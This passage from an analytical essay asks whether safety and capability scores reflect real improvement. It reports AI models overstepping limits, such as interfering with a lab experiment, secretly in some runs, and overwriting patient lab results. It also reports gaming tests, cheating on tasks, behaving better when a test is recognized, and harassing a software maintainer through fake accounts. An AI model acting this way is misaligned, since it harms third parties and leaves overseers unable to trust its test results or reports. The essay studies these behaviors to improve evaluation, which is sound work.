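One could estimate the effect by comparing Anthropic's change on the original test with the change at, say, five other developers. But the 2025 report covered those developers' models too, so if they also responded to it, the estimate would be too small. Even if only Anthropic responded, a permutation test across the six developers could not give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

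*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 report, covers models from six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot). But its four scenarios are new, so there are no earlier scores to compare with.

Their results are more useful for checking Claude's behavior outside the original test. In one scenario, an AI agent has objected to an experiment that its lab is about to run, and it has the access needed to interfere. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. None of the five Claude models interfered secretly. Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs (95% interval about 22% to 61%) and told the team that it had. Opus 4.7 did so in 2 runs.

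These rates aren't a fair basis for ranking the developers, because Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scenario refined on Grok or GPT-5.5 might well have made those models look worse. Still, 8 runs out of 20 is enough to show that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule out unauthorized action in other settings.

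### Older and newer models on another test

Scores on capability benchmarks nearly always rise from one model generation to the next, but good behavior doesn't improve as reliably. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database has only 30, plus 25 whose lab results are just over the limit. One model called those 25 results data entry errors and overwrote them.

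Each scenario comes in two versions, one that demands the result and one that only mentions how much it matters. Four AI models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. Li and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine product families. The changes are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates.

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change |
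|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Violations fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are statistically distinguishable from zero. Violations rose by an average of about 1.3 points, so these results show no sign of a general improvement that would have happened anyway. If the same was true of blackmail, general progress is less likely to explain a large fall in blackmail at one developer than to explain a rise in coding scores. But the two tests measure different things, and a few pairs of models can't establish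 a trend.

Comparing the two Claude models can't show whether Anthropic's new training helped on ODCV-Bench, because Opus 4.5 had already received it. Opus 4.5 also had a violation rate of 1.3%, which left almost no room for improvement. Running Opus 4 or 4.1 on the same scenarios would be more informative. Li and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't support causal claims about training.

Their results also show how much a model's conduct can depend on the setting. In two scenarios, an agent checks whether research data meet a statistical threshold and then writes a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A developer that trained on one of these scenarios and tested on the other could easily mistake the difference between them for an effect of its training.

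### When a model recognizes the test

Measured misbehavior can also fall because models get better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of its test scenarios as tests. It misbehaves at rate *u* when it doesn't recognize the test and at rate *r* when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − a)u + ar

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested (*u*) and never when it does (*r*). If the share of test cases it recognizes as tests (*a*) rises from 10% to 50%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 9% to 5%. The rate in ordinary use, where the model doesn't think it is being tested, is still 10%.

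Comparing an artificial test with a realistic one doesn't solve this. As models improve, they will probably notice the artificial scenario sooner, so misbehavior will fall faster on that test. A difference-in-differences comparison would then suggest that the developer had trained for the artificial test even if it hadn't.

Evaluation awareness has already made the blackmail test less informative. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports almost perfect behavior on a later version of the suite, but the company withheld the full results because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic said this had "largely invalidated" them. Haiku 4.5 was also one of the two production models trained on honeypots, which may have made such scenarios easier to recognize. Its good behavior could therefore come from better values, practice or recognizing the test, and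 readers can't tell which from the score.

In the broader audit, after Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios, Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of being aware it was being tested in 9% of 830 transcripts, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5, the other model trained on honeypots, behaved "unusually well" after recognizing a test, according to its system card, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

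Models' awareness of being tested has become a bigger problem since then. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it looked for this awareness inside the model as well as in what the model wrote. In 43% of the audit transcripts, it found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these figures don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

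Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model knows about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with a task on which models tend to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
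|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line that made the test obvious, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one, and with it the difference was 46 points. An evaluator who included the line would therefore have measured twice as much improvement as one who left it out. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task with flawed grading.

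Awareness of being tested can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Their performance improved substantially when they were told the evaluation's correct purpose and worsened substantially when they were told a wrong one. A developer's scores could therefore improve because its newer models guess the purpose of the test more accurately, while their behavior in real use stays the same.

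In 12 of its 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Awareness of a possible test didn't prevent the sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether it had any effect.

### A test that involved real people

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 harassed a real person during a safety test run by UK AISI. The test was a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the model had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer never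 did.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test was therefore not a reliable excuse. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

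Newer models behaved much better in these recreations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test. Both explanations could be true. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a training method called deliberative alignment greatly reduced deceptive behavior, but part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

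### Training until the tests pass

Critics of Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 argued more generally in 2025 that a released model is bound to pass a company's tests if the company runs them on many checkpoints, adjusts the training whenever the results are bad, and releases a model once they are good. Passing would then be weak evidence that the model behaves well outside those tests.

Suppose there is an even chance that a developer's new training has fixed a problem. A model with the fix always passes the test, and a model without it passes by luck 20% of the time. If the developer tests one model and it passes, the probability that the fix worked rises from 50% to

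0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

Now suppose the developer tests ten checkpoints and releases one that passes. Even if the fix failed, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the probability that the fix worked rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89) = 53%

If luck is independent between checkpoints, the test has become almost worthless. In practice, it would keep more of its value because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other.

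A held-out test, one that the developer has not used to guide training, can restore much of the lost information. If the released model then passes an equally good held-out test on the first attempt, the probability that the fix worked rises from 53% to about 85%. Anthropic's reply to the criticism relies on tests of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues say they focused on agentic misalignment partly because the test was very different from the rest of Claude's training, and looked for ways to improve results on it without training on similar scenarios. Anthropic researchers have also said that they relied on both fixed tests and changing ones run by people and auditor models, and gave less weight to tests that had influenced training. They conceded that the separation between testing and training wasn't strict.

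Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on close imitations of the blackmail test, so it was not held out for them. For Opus 4.5 and later models, it was held out from the training data, but the researchers had used it to choose among training methods. Whenever a company reacts to a bad result on a held-out test, that test also starts to guide training, so the company keeps needing new tests. Even then, a model that recognizes both old and new tests can pass them all without behaving better in ordinary use.

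Developers can check whether behavior improves outside the test only by observing ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of deployed models among the company's methods, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests of new models found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

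If monitors still work well enough, a company could test new safety training directly. It could give randomly chosen users a model with the new training and everyone else the same model without it, then compare how often the monitors confirm a serious violation. Suppose violations occur in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and the new training halves that rate. The company would need roughly 470,000 sessions with each version for an 80% chance of a significant result. An outside evaluator could never collect that many, but a large developer easily could.

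## What happened when schools, hospitals and carmakers faced new targets?

Economists studied how hospitals and schools respond to new targets long before anyone asked the same question about AI benchmarks. They often had a comparison group, because a target applied in one country or state but not its neighbor. They could also check outcomes the target didn't cover, such as deaths or scores on a different exam. If a hospital or school has only learned to score well on the target, those other outcomes should stay the same or get worse.

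### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the 1990s, patients of the United Kingdom's National Health Service (NHS) often waited many months for operations that weren't urgent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took over health policy from the central government in 1999, and in 2000 only England adopted strict waiting-time targets. By March 2001 no patient was supposed to wait more than 18 months for hospital admission, and the limit fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results and could fire managers who missed the targets, a system people called "targets and terror". Scotland kept an older limit of 12 months, but it had no strong sanctions and didn't publish waiting times for individual hospitals.

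This was a fairly good natural experiment, because Scotland gained control of its health service for reasons unrelated to waiting lists. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared waits in the two countries in the two years before the change and the four years from 2000, leaving out the transition year. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates at several points in the distribution of waits.

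| Point in the distribution | Effect on English waits, in days |
|---|---|
| Shortest 10% (10th percentile) | +0.9 |
| Median | +1.0 (not significant) |
| 75th percentile | −11.4 |
| Longest 10% (90th percentile) | −55.4 |
| Average | −12.7 |

The longest waits fell the most, as expected from a limit on maximum waits. Short waits grew by about a day.

Going by the study's coefficients, the average wait fell by only four or five days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland. Most of the 13-day effect therefore depends on assuming that English waits would also have lengthened without targets. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed the Scottish pattern, which gives this assumption some support. The trends in England and Scotland were roughly parallel before 2000, although the longest English waits had already begun to shorten slightly.

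England and Scotland also counted patients differently. In December 2002, Scotland left 28% of the people on its waiting lists out of its published figures, for instance because they had turned down an appointment or because doctors considered their cases a low priority. In those figures, hardly anyone in Scotland waited more than a year. In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) put as many of these patients as they could back into the data and also used a third source, hospital discharge records. The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the source.

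With only two countries, the comparison has the same weakness as a study of one developer that adopts a benchmark. England improved the most of the four UK countries, but a permutation test across four countries gives a p-value of just 1/4, which is weak evidence. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales, which after 2001 differed mainly in how they treated hospitals that failed. An earlier version of the study also found that the English system shortened waits. But England is the treated country in both comparisons, so adding Wales doesn't rule out that something else happened in England at the same time.

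Differences between English hospitals provide better evidence on that point. Every hospital had the same limit, but some had many more patients close to it than others. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. Each additional percentage point of pressure led to just under 1% more admissions. A hospital near the top of the range admitted about 400 more patients per quarter than one near the bottom. The researchers found a similar increase of 11%, or about 440 patients at an average hospital, when they compared England with Scotland.

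Pressure also made hospitals take more patients off the list. A hospital near the top of the range suspended about 70 more patients per quarter, which paused the count of their waiting time, and removed about 180 more altogether. Suspensions can't explain the 13-day effect, because the researchers calculated waits from discharge records, which count all the time since the decision to admit, including time spent suspended. Removals are a bigger problem, because patients who were never admitted don't appear in those records. Some removed patients had died, recovered or gone elsewhere, so taking them off the list was good administration, but nobody knows how many of the others still needed treatment.

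### What happened to care that had no target

Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals neglected other patients to meet the targets, either by admitting fewer emergency patients or by sending people home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission averaged 1.7%, and it fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. Among heart attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points more.

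Something other than the targets probably saved those lives, because within England the hospitals under more pressure did not have significantly different death rates from the others. The results are better evidence that the targets did no serious harm to the patients whom hospitals treated, but they don't cover people who never got into hospital.

The within-England comparison also helped avoid the wrong conclusion that hospitals had gamed the limit by relabeling patients. The limit did not apply to "planned" admissions, such as a course of chemotherapy, so a hospital could avoid it by relabeling ordinary patients as planned. Hospitals under more pressure did not add more planned patients than others, and the planned share of admissions had started rising before the targets. Without this evidence, the share's 9.5 percentage point larger rise in England than in Scotland would look like widespread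 relabeling.

### Corrected times and lost appointments

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of gaming from the same period, including from ambulance services and emergency departments. Since 1996, ambulances had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. After the government made the target a key part of each service's public rating, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

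An official investigation found that about a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly between seven and nine minutes. Some of these records instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly late arrivals. But the spike doesn't show how much of the overall improvement was false. Changing 8.5 minutes to 8 can't explain how a service went from reaching 40% of calls within eight minutes to reaching 70%, unless a large share of its calls fell in that narrow range.

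Emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours, and hospitals reported their own results. Surveys that asked patients how long they had spent in the department provide an independent measure.

| Share of patients dealt with within four hours | 2002 or 2002–03 | 2004–05 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' own figures | 77% | 96% | 19 points |
| Patients' survey answers | 69% | 77% | 8 points |

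Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but if they do so to the same extent each time, the error has little effect on the measured rise. The survey suggests that emergency departments did get faster, though by less than half as much as the official figures indicate. This comparison is rough because the survey and the official figures don't cover exactly the same dates. Part of the gap may come from how hospitals behaved during the period that counted toward the target. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations during that period. Some hospitals also made ambulances wait outside with their patients until staff were confident of seeing the patients within four hours.

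The most serious harm occurred in care that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number may be higher. National death rates would not have revealed this harm because they don't count vision loss. An untargeted outcome can help detect a suspected harm only if that harm would change it.

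Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because no one audited the figures systematically. This is probably too pessimistic for hospital waiting lists, given Propper and colleagues' results from discharge records, which neither government used to judge performance. It is fair for ambulance times, because the only records came from the ambulance services themselves.

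### A law that covered every American school

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required every US state to test its public school students in reading and mathematics each year and to sanction schools that repeatedly fell short. There was no obvious comparison group because the law covered the whole country at once. Published benchmarks present a similar problem because they reach every developer at once.

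Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states by how much the law changed their rules. By their count, about half the states already had similar rules, and some state officials complained that the law duplicated them. If such rules affect learning, scores should have changed most in the states that had none before.

The researchers measured the "dose" in each state by the number of years since 1991 that its schools had gone without such rules. A state with no earlier rules had a dose six years larger than one that introduced them in 1997. Their model allows each additional year of dose to produce an immediate jump in scores, *j*, and faster growth every year after that, *g*. By 2007, five years after the law's start, the estimated effect on a state without earlier rules, relative to the 1997 adopter, is

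6j + (6 × 5)g

Both parts are deviations from the trend before the law. This matters because states with earlier rules had been improving faster during the 1990s. Comparing the two groups' average scores before and after 2002 would have mixed that difference in trends with the law's effect.

The scores came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam with no consequences for schools, so schools had little reason to drill students for it or keep weak students away. NAEP also has the same standard everywhere, whereas each state writes its own test and can lower the pass mark.

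By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The effect in eighth grade was less than half as large and not statistically significant in the main analysis. After 2002, fourth-grade scores kept rising at about the old rate in states that already had the rules, while growth in the other states sped up until it matched that rate. One would expect this pattern if the rules were responsible.

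The method didn't work for reading. Fourth-grade reading scores fell in 1994 and rose sharply in 2002, before the law had taken effect, so there was no steady trend to measure a deviation from. Dee and Jacob consider the effect on reading uncertain.

Critics had warned that schools would neglect other subjects, and 71% of school districts in one survey said they had cut elementary teaching time in at least one of them. The researchers found no significant effect on NAEP science scores, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. This is reasonably good evidence that science didn't suffer much, though they had only one year of fourth-grade science scores from before the law. They had no comparable results for art, music or history.

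The estimate covers all the effects of the new rules. Jacob and Dee (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, found that school districts' spending rose significantly in response to the law, so some of the gain in mathematics may have come from that spending rather than from the tests.

Researchers could use the same kind of comparison for an AI benchmark. A new coding benchmark should change training little at a developer that already had a good coding test of its own, and more at one that had none. Outsiders would need to know which internal tests each developer used before the benchmark appeared, and they usually don't.

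### Chicago's two exams

Chicago had introduced consequences for test results earlier, in the 1996–97 school year. Students in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up. The district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met the national norm in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities whose scores had followed a similar path until 1996. After that, Chicago's scores on the Iowa test rose more than the other cities' scores, by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. On their own, these large effects would make the policy look like a great success.

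But the same students also took a state exam that had no consequences under the new policy. Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois cities on this exam for several years, and its progress in third and sixth grade did not visibly speed up after the policy began. After adjusting for earlier trends, Jacob found no gain comparable to the one on the Iowa test, and the estimates were slightly negative. Eighth graders did improve somewhat around the time their version of the policy started.

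The state exam is an imperfect control. It put somewhat more weight on problem-solving than the Iowa test did, so students could have made real progress in arithmetic that barely raised their state scores. Also, before the policy, Illinois published schools' results on the state exam and used them to put weak schools on a watch list, while Chicago paid little attention to the Iowa test. Some of the earlier gains on the state exam may therefore have come from preparation that teachers later dropped to prepare students for the Iowa test. If so, the lack of acceleration in state scores partly reflects a switch of targets, as when AI developers move from one coding benchmark to another, and students might have learned more than those scores show.

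Jacob also looked at individual questions on the Iowa test, using a version that the city had given in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which make up much of the Iowa test, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as interpreting data. This suggests that teachers concentrated on skills that were common on the test and easy to teach.

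In reading, by contrast, the gains were similar across types of question, but they were 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and 6.7 points on the last fifth. The most likely explanation is that students used to give up before the end and now kept trying. Their scores then better reflected what they could already do, although they may not have become much better readers. Something similar happens when a developer gives an AI model more computing time for a benchmark.

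In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt used sudden jumps in scores and suspicious strings of identical answers to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. According to Jacob, though, increased cheating could explain only a tiny part of the city's overall gain in scores.

Across the country, accountability raised scores on an exam without consequences, but in Chicago it didn't, and timing could be part of the reason. The Illinois results stop in 1998, two years after the policy began, because the state then changed its exam. Dee and Jacob's estimate is for 2007, five years after the law. Drilling for a test can raise scores within months, whereas better teaching may take years to raise them. The two policies and exams also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish why the results differed.

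### The passenger side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, introduced a new crash test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the barrier overlaps a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side. The crash resembles hitting a tree or a pole with the front corner, and it largely bypasses the structures that absorb the force of an ordinary frontal collision. About 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

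That year IIHS crash-tested the other side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results. "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Vehicle | Driver side | Passenger side | Structure on the passenger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | About the same |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | About the same |
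| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | About the same |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

Comparing the two sides of one car avoids many of the problems of comparing one company with another. Both sides have the same maker, budget and model year, and both could benefit equally from general progress in steel or airbags. The passenger side serves as a matched unpublished test.

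The ratings alone exaggerate the difference, however. All seven vehicles had the top rating on the driver's side, so the passenger side could only tie or do worse. IIHS chose them because of those ratings, and some may have been a little lucky in the first test. For the Tucson and the CR-V, the differences are small enough to be ordinary variation between crashes. The Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags, though its structure held up equally well on both sides. The intrusion measurements are more convincing because they could have favored either side. Four of the seven vehicles were clearly weaker on the passenger side and none was clearly stronger, and ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 inches.

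The two sides might have differed even without the test. For example, the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals give the driver's side some additional bracing. A true difference-in-differences estimate would subtract the gap that existed between the sides before 2012, but IIHS doesn't report any tests that measure it. IIHS could have measured that gap by crashing both sides of an older design.

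IIHS did run a useful check, using an older test in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. It tried this on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. In countries where people drive on the left, the driver sits on the other side, and testers there crash the car on that side. Carmakers that sell the same design around the world therefore had a reason to protect both sides in this type of crash. No one else ran the narrower test. In terms of ratings, the RAV4's triple difference is

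(good − poor) − (good − good) = 3 − 0 = 3 rating steps

The RAV4 was weaker on the passenger side only in the test that IIHS alone ran, and IIHS didn't check that side. For this one model, that is strong evidence that its maker designed for the test.

Carmakers may have had good reasons to design for the test. IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more vehicles quickly, and a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. The RAV4 did become stronger on the driver's side. Comparing the two sides also misses any improvement made to both. If Hyundai strengthened both sides of the Tucson equally because of the test, the comparison would show no effect, even though that was the best way to respond.

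After these results, IIHS added a passenger-side test. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. Carmakers evidently could protect passengers once IIHS tested for it, but with both sides tested, neither could serve as a control.

### Whether good ratings save lives

*Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) examines whether crash-test ratings predict driver deaths on the road. It matches driver-side ratings with frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 and compares driver deaths per police-recorded crash, adjusting for the vehicle's type and weight and the driver's characteristics. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal.

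The 12% figure may sound small because it covers all frontal crashes, since federal records don't identify the kind that the test imitates. In an earlier IIHS study, that kind made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers. If it also accounts for a quarter of frontal-crash deaths, and a good rating prevents deaths only in those crashes, then the rating would cut the risk of death in them by nearly half.

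This is evidence that the test measures something real, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of introducing the test, because it compares cars with different ratings and some cars would have become good anyway. Suppose that without the test, half of new cars would now be good and half poor, and that the test made all of them good. Average risk would then have fallen by about 6%, not 12%. If carmakers had already been planning the same changes, the test would have had no effect, even though drivers in good-rated cars would still be 12% safer than drivers in poor-rated ones.

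The rating may also get credit for other differences between cars and between their drivers. Companies that redesigned a car's structure probably updated its airbags and brakes at the same time, and careful people may prefer highly rated cars. Adjusting for weight and for the driver's age or sex would remove only part of this bias. To estimate the effect of introducing the test, a researcher would need a comparison over time, such as how driver and front-seat passenger deaths in the same models changed after each redesign. If the structural changes protected only drivers, the gap between driver and passenger deaths should have widened after 2012 and narrowed again after IIHS began testing the passenger side.

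### Choosing an outcome that nobody targeted

In most of these cases, the target led to some real improvement and some narrow adaptation. English hospitals treated more patients but also removed more from the waiting list without treating them. Toyota made a car safer for the driver but not for the passenger. The useful question is therefore how much of each occurred, rather than whether an organization "gamed" a measure or truly improved, and answering it requires evidence other than the targeted measure.

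Researchers have used three kinds of untargeted outcome. The first is another measurement of the same thing, such as patients' own reports of their waits. It can reveal false records and tricks that depend on the original method of measurement, but not harm to other work. The second is a neighboring task that the target leaves out, such as science lessons, follow-up appointments or safety on a car's passenger side. This can reveal neglect, though a poor result there doesn't mean the targeted gain was false. The third is the final goal, such as fewer deaths. It matters most, but many other things affect it, and it may be too crude to show a real change.

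For a coding benchmark, these checks would be a matched unpublished test, a test on a different kind of programming work, and a measure of whether users' software works better. A model could pass the first and fail the other two, so an evaluator who can run only one should choose the one that would detect the failure that seems most likely.

Untargeted outcomes also become targets over time. IIHS's passenger test was an untargeted check in 2016 but soon became another target. Similarly, a held-out audit of Claude stops being held out once Anthropic changes its training in response.

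### Where AI developers differ

Researchers could compare scores in 39 states and admissions at around 200 English hospitals, but only about ten companies train leading AI models. In the crash tests, though, seven cars were enough to find a large effect, because each car served as its own control and the gaps were enormous. Comparisons within a single model, such as between public and secret questions, are therefore more promising for AI than comparisons between companies, although they miss improvements that affect both sides of the comparison.

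AI also improves much faster than schools or hospitals. The law's 7-point effect on mathematics took five years to build up, and researchers could detect it because scores had risen fairly steadily before. A similar effect in AI would be very hard to detect because scores jump from one model to the next.

The most important difference may be how easily an organization can tailor its work to the test. A hospital that wants shorter waits has to find surgeons and beds, and a carmaker has to add steel to every car it sells. The clearest narrow adaptation appeared where there were easier options, such as changing an ambulance's recorded arrival time or drilling students in fractions instead of teaching them to reason. An AI developer can buy or generate thousands of practice tasks in a benchmark's format, train on them once, and copy the result to every user at almost no cost. Chicago's exams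 and the ambulance records are therefore probably better guides to what AI developers will do than the hospital waiting lists, even though the waiting-list study is stronger research.

A car also can't recognize the barrier and behave differently, as a model may do in a safety evaluation.

Finally, the outcome data in these studies mostly came from people with no stake in the target. Registrars recorded the deaths, police officers reported the crashes, and a federal agency ran the exam. The closest equivalent for AI models is records of ordinary use, and the developers themselves hold most of those.

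## Have legal thresholds and public ratings changed what AI developers do?

Researchers can see how companies respond to a law with a numerical threshold even when the law applies to all of them at once, as the No Child Left Behind Act did to American schools. If companies change their plans to avoid a legal duty, more cases than expected will fall just on the exempt side of the threshold and fewer just on the other side, a pattern economists call bunching.

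### Cars just over the line

The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new passenger cars rises in steps as fuel economy gets worse. A carmaker owes $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Fuel economy labels also create steps because they round to whole numbers. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers responded to both policies by manipulating their ratings so that cars just qualified for a lower tax or a higher rating on the label.

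These invented figures show how the estimate works.

| Rating (miles per gallon) | Actual number of models | Number predicted without the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | 21 | 20 |
| 22.2 | 19 | 20 |
| 22.3 | 12 | 20 |
| 22.4 | 6 | 20 |
| 22.5 | 35 | 20 |
| 22.6 | 27 | 20 |
| 22.7 | 19 | 20 |
| 22.8 | 21 | 20 |

The researcher first counts the models in narrow bands. Next, the researcher sets aside the bands closest to the line (here 22.3 to 22.6), fits a smooth curve to the others, and uses it to predict how many models the missing bands would have held. Then

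excess above the line = (35 − 20) + (27 − 20) = 22

shortfall below the line = (20 − 12) + (20 − 6) = 22

The two figures match, which suggests that carmakers moved about 22 models across the line. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that averages 40 typically varies by only about 6.

This method needs no control group and no data from before the tax. It assumes that the counts would have been smooth around 22.5 without the tax. Researchers can check this assumption by looking for similar jumps at ratings where nothing changes.

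Bunching shows that companies responded, but the response may achieve very little. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon uses 2.4 gallons less than one that gets 22.4. The method also misses any carmaker that redesigned a car from 18 to 25 miles per gallon because of the tax, since that car ends up far from the threshold.

### The European threshold for training compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company can avoid them by using less training compute. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026. If developers were avoiding the duties, unusually many models would have used 8 or 9 × 10^24 operations and unusually few would have used slightly more than 10^25.

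There seems to be no published study of bunching in training compute, and such a study would have trouble detecting it, partly because there are so few models. Suppose a smooth curve predicts four models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and researchers find eight. That is a larger relative excess than in the car example, but chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 20.

Researchers also have to estimate the compute, because most well-known commercial models come without a published figure, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out. A common rule for language models is

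compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

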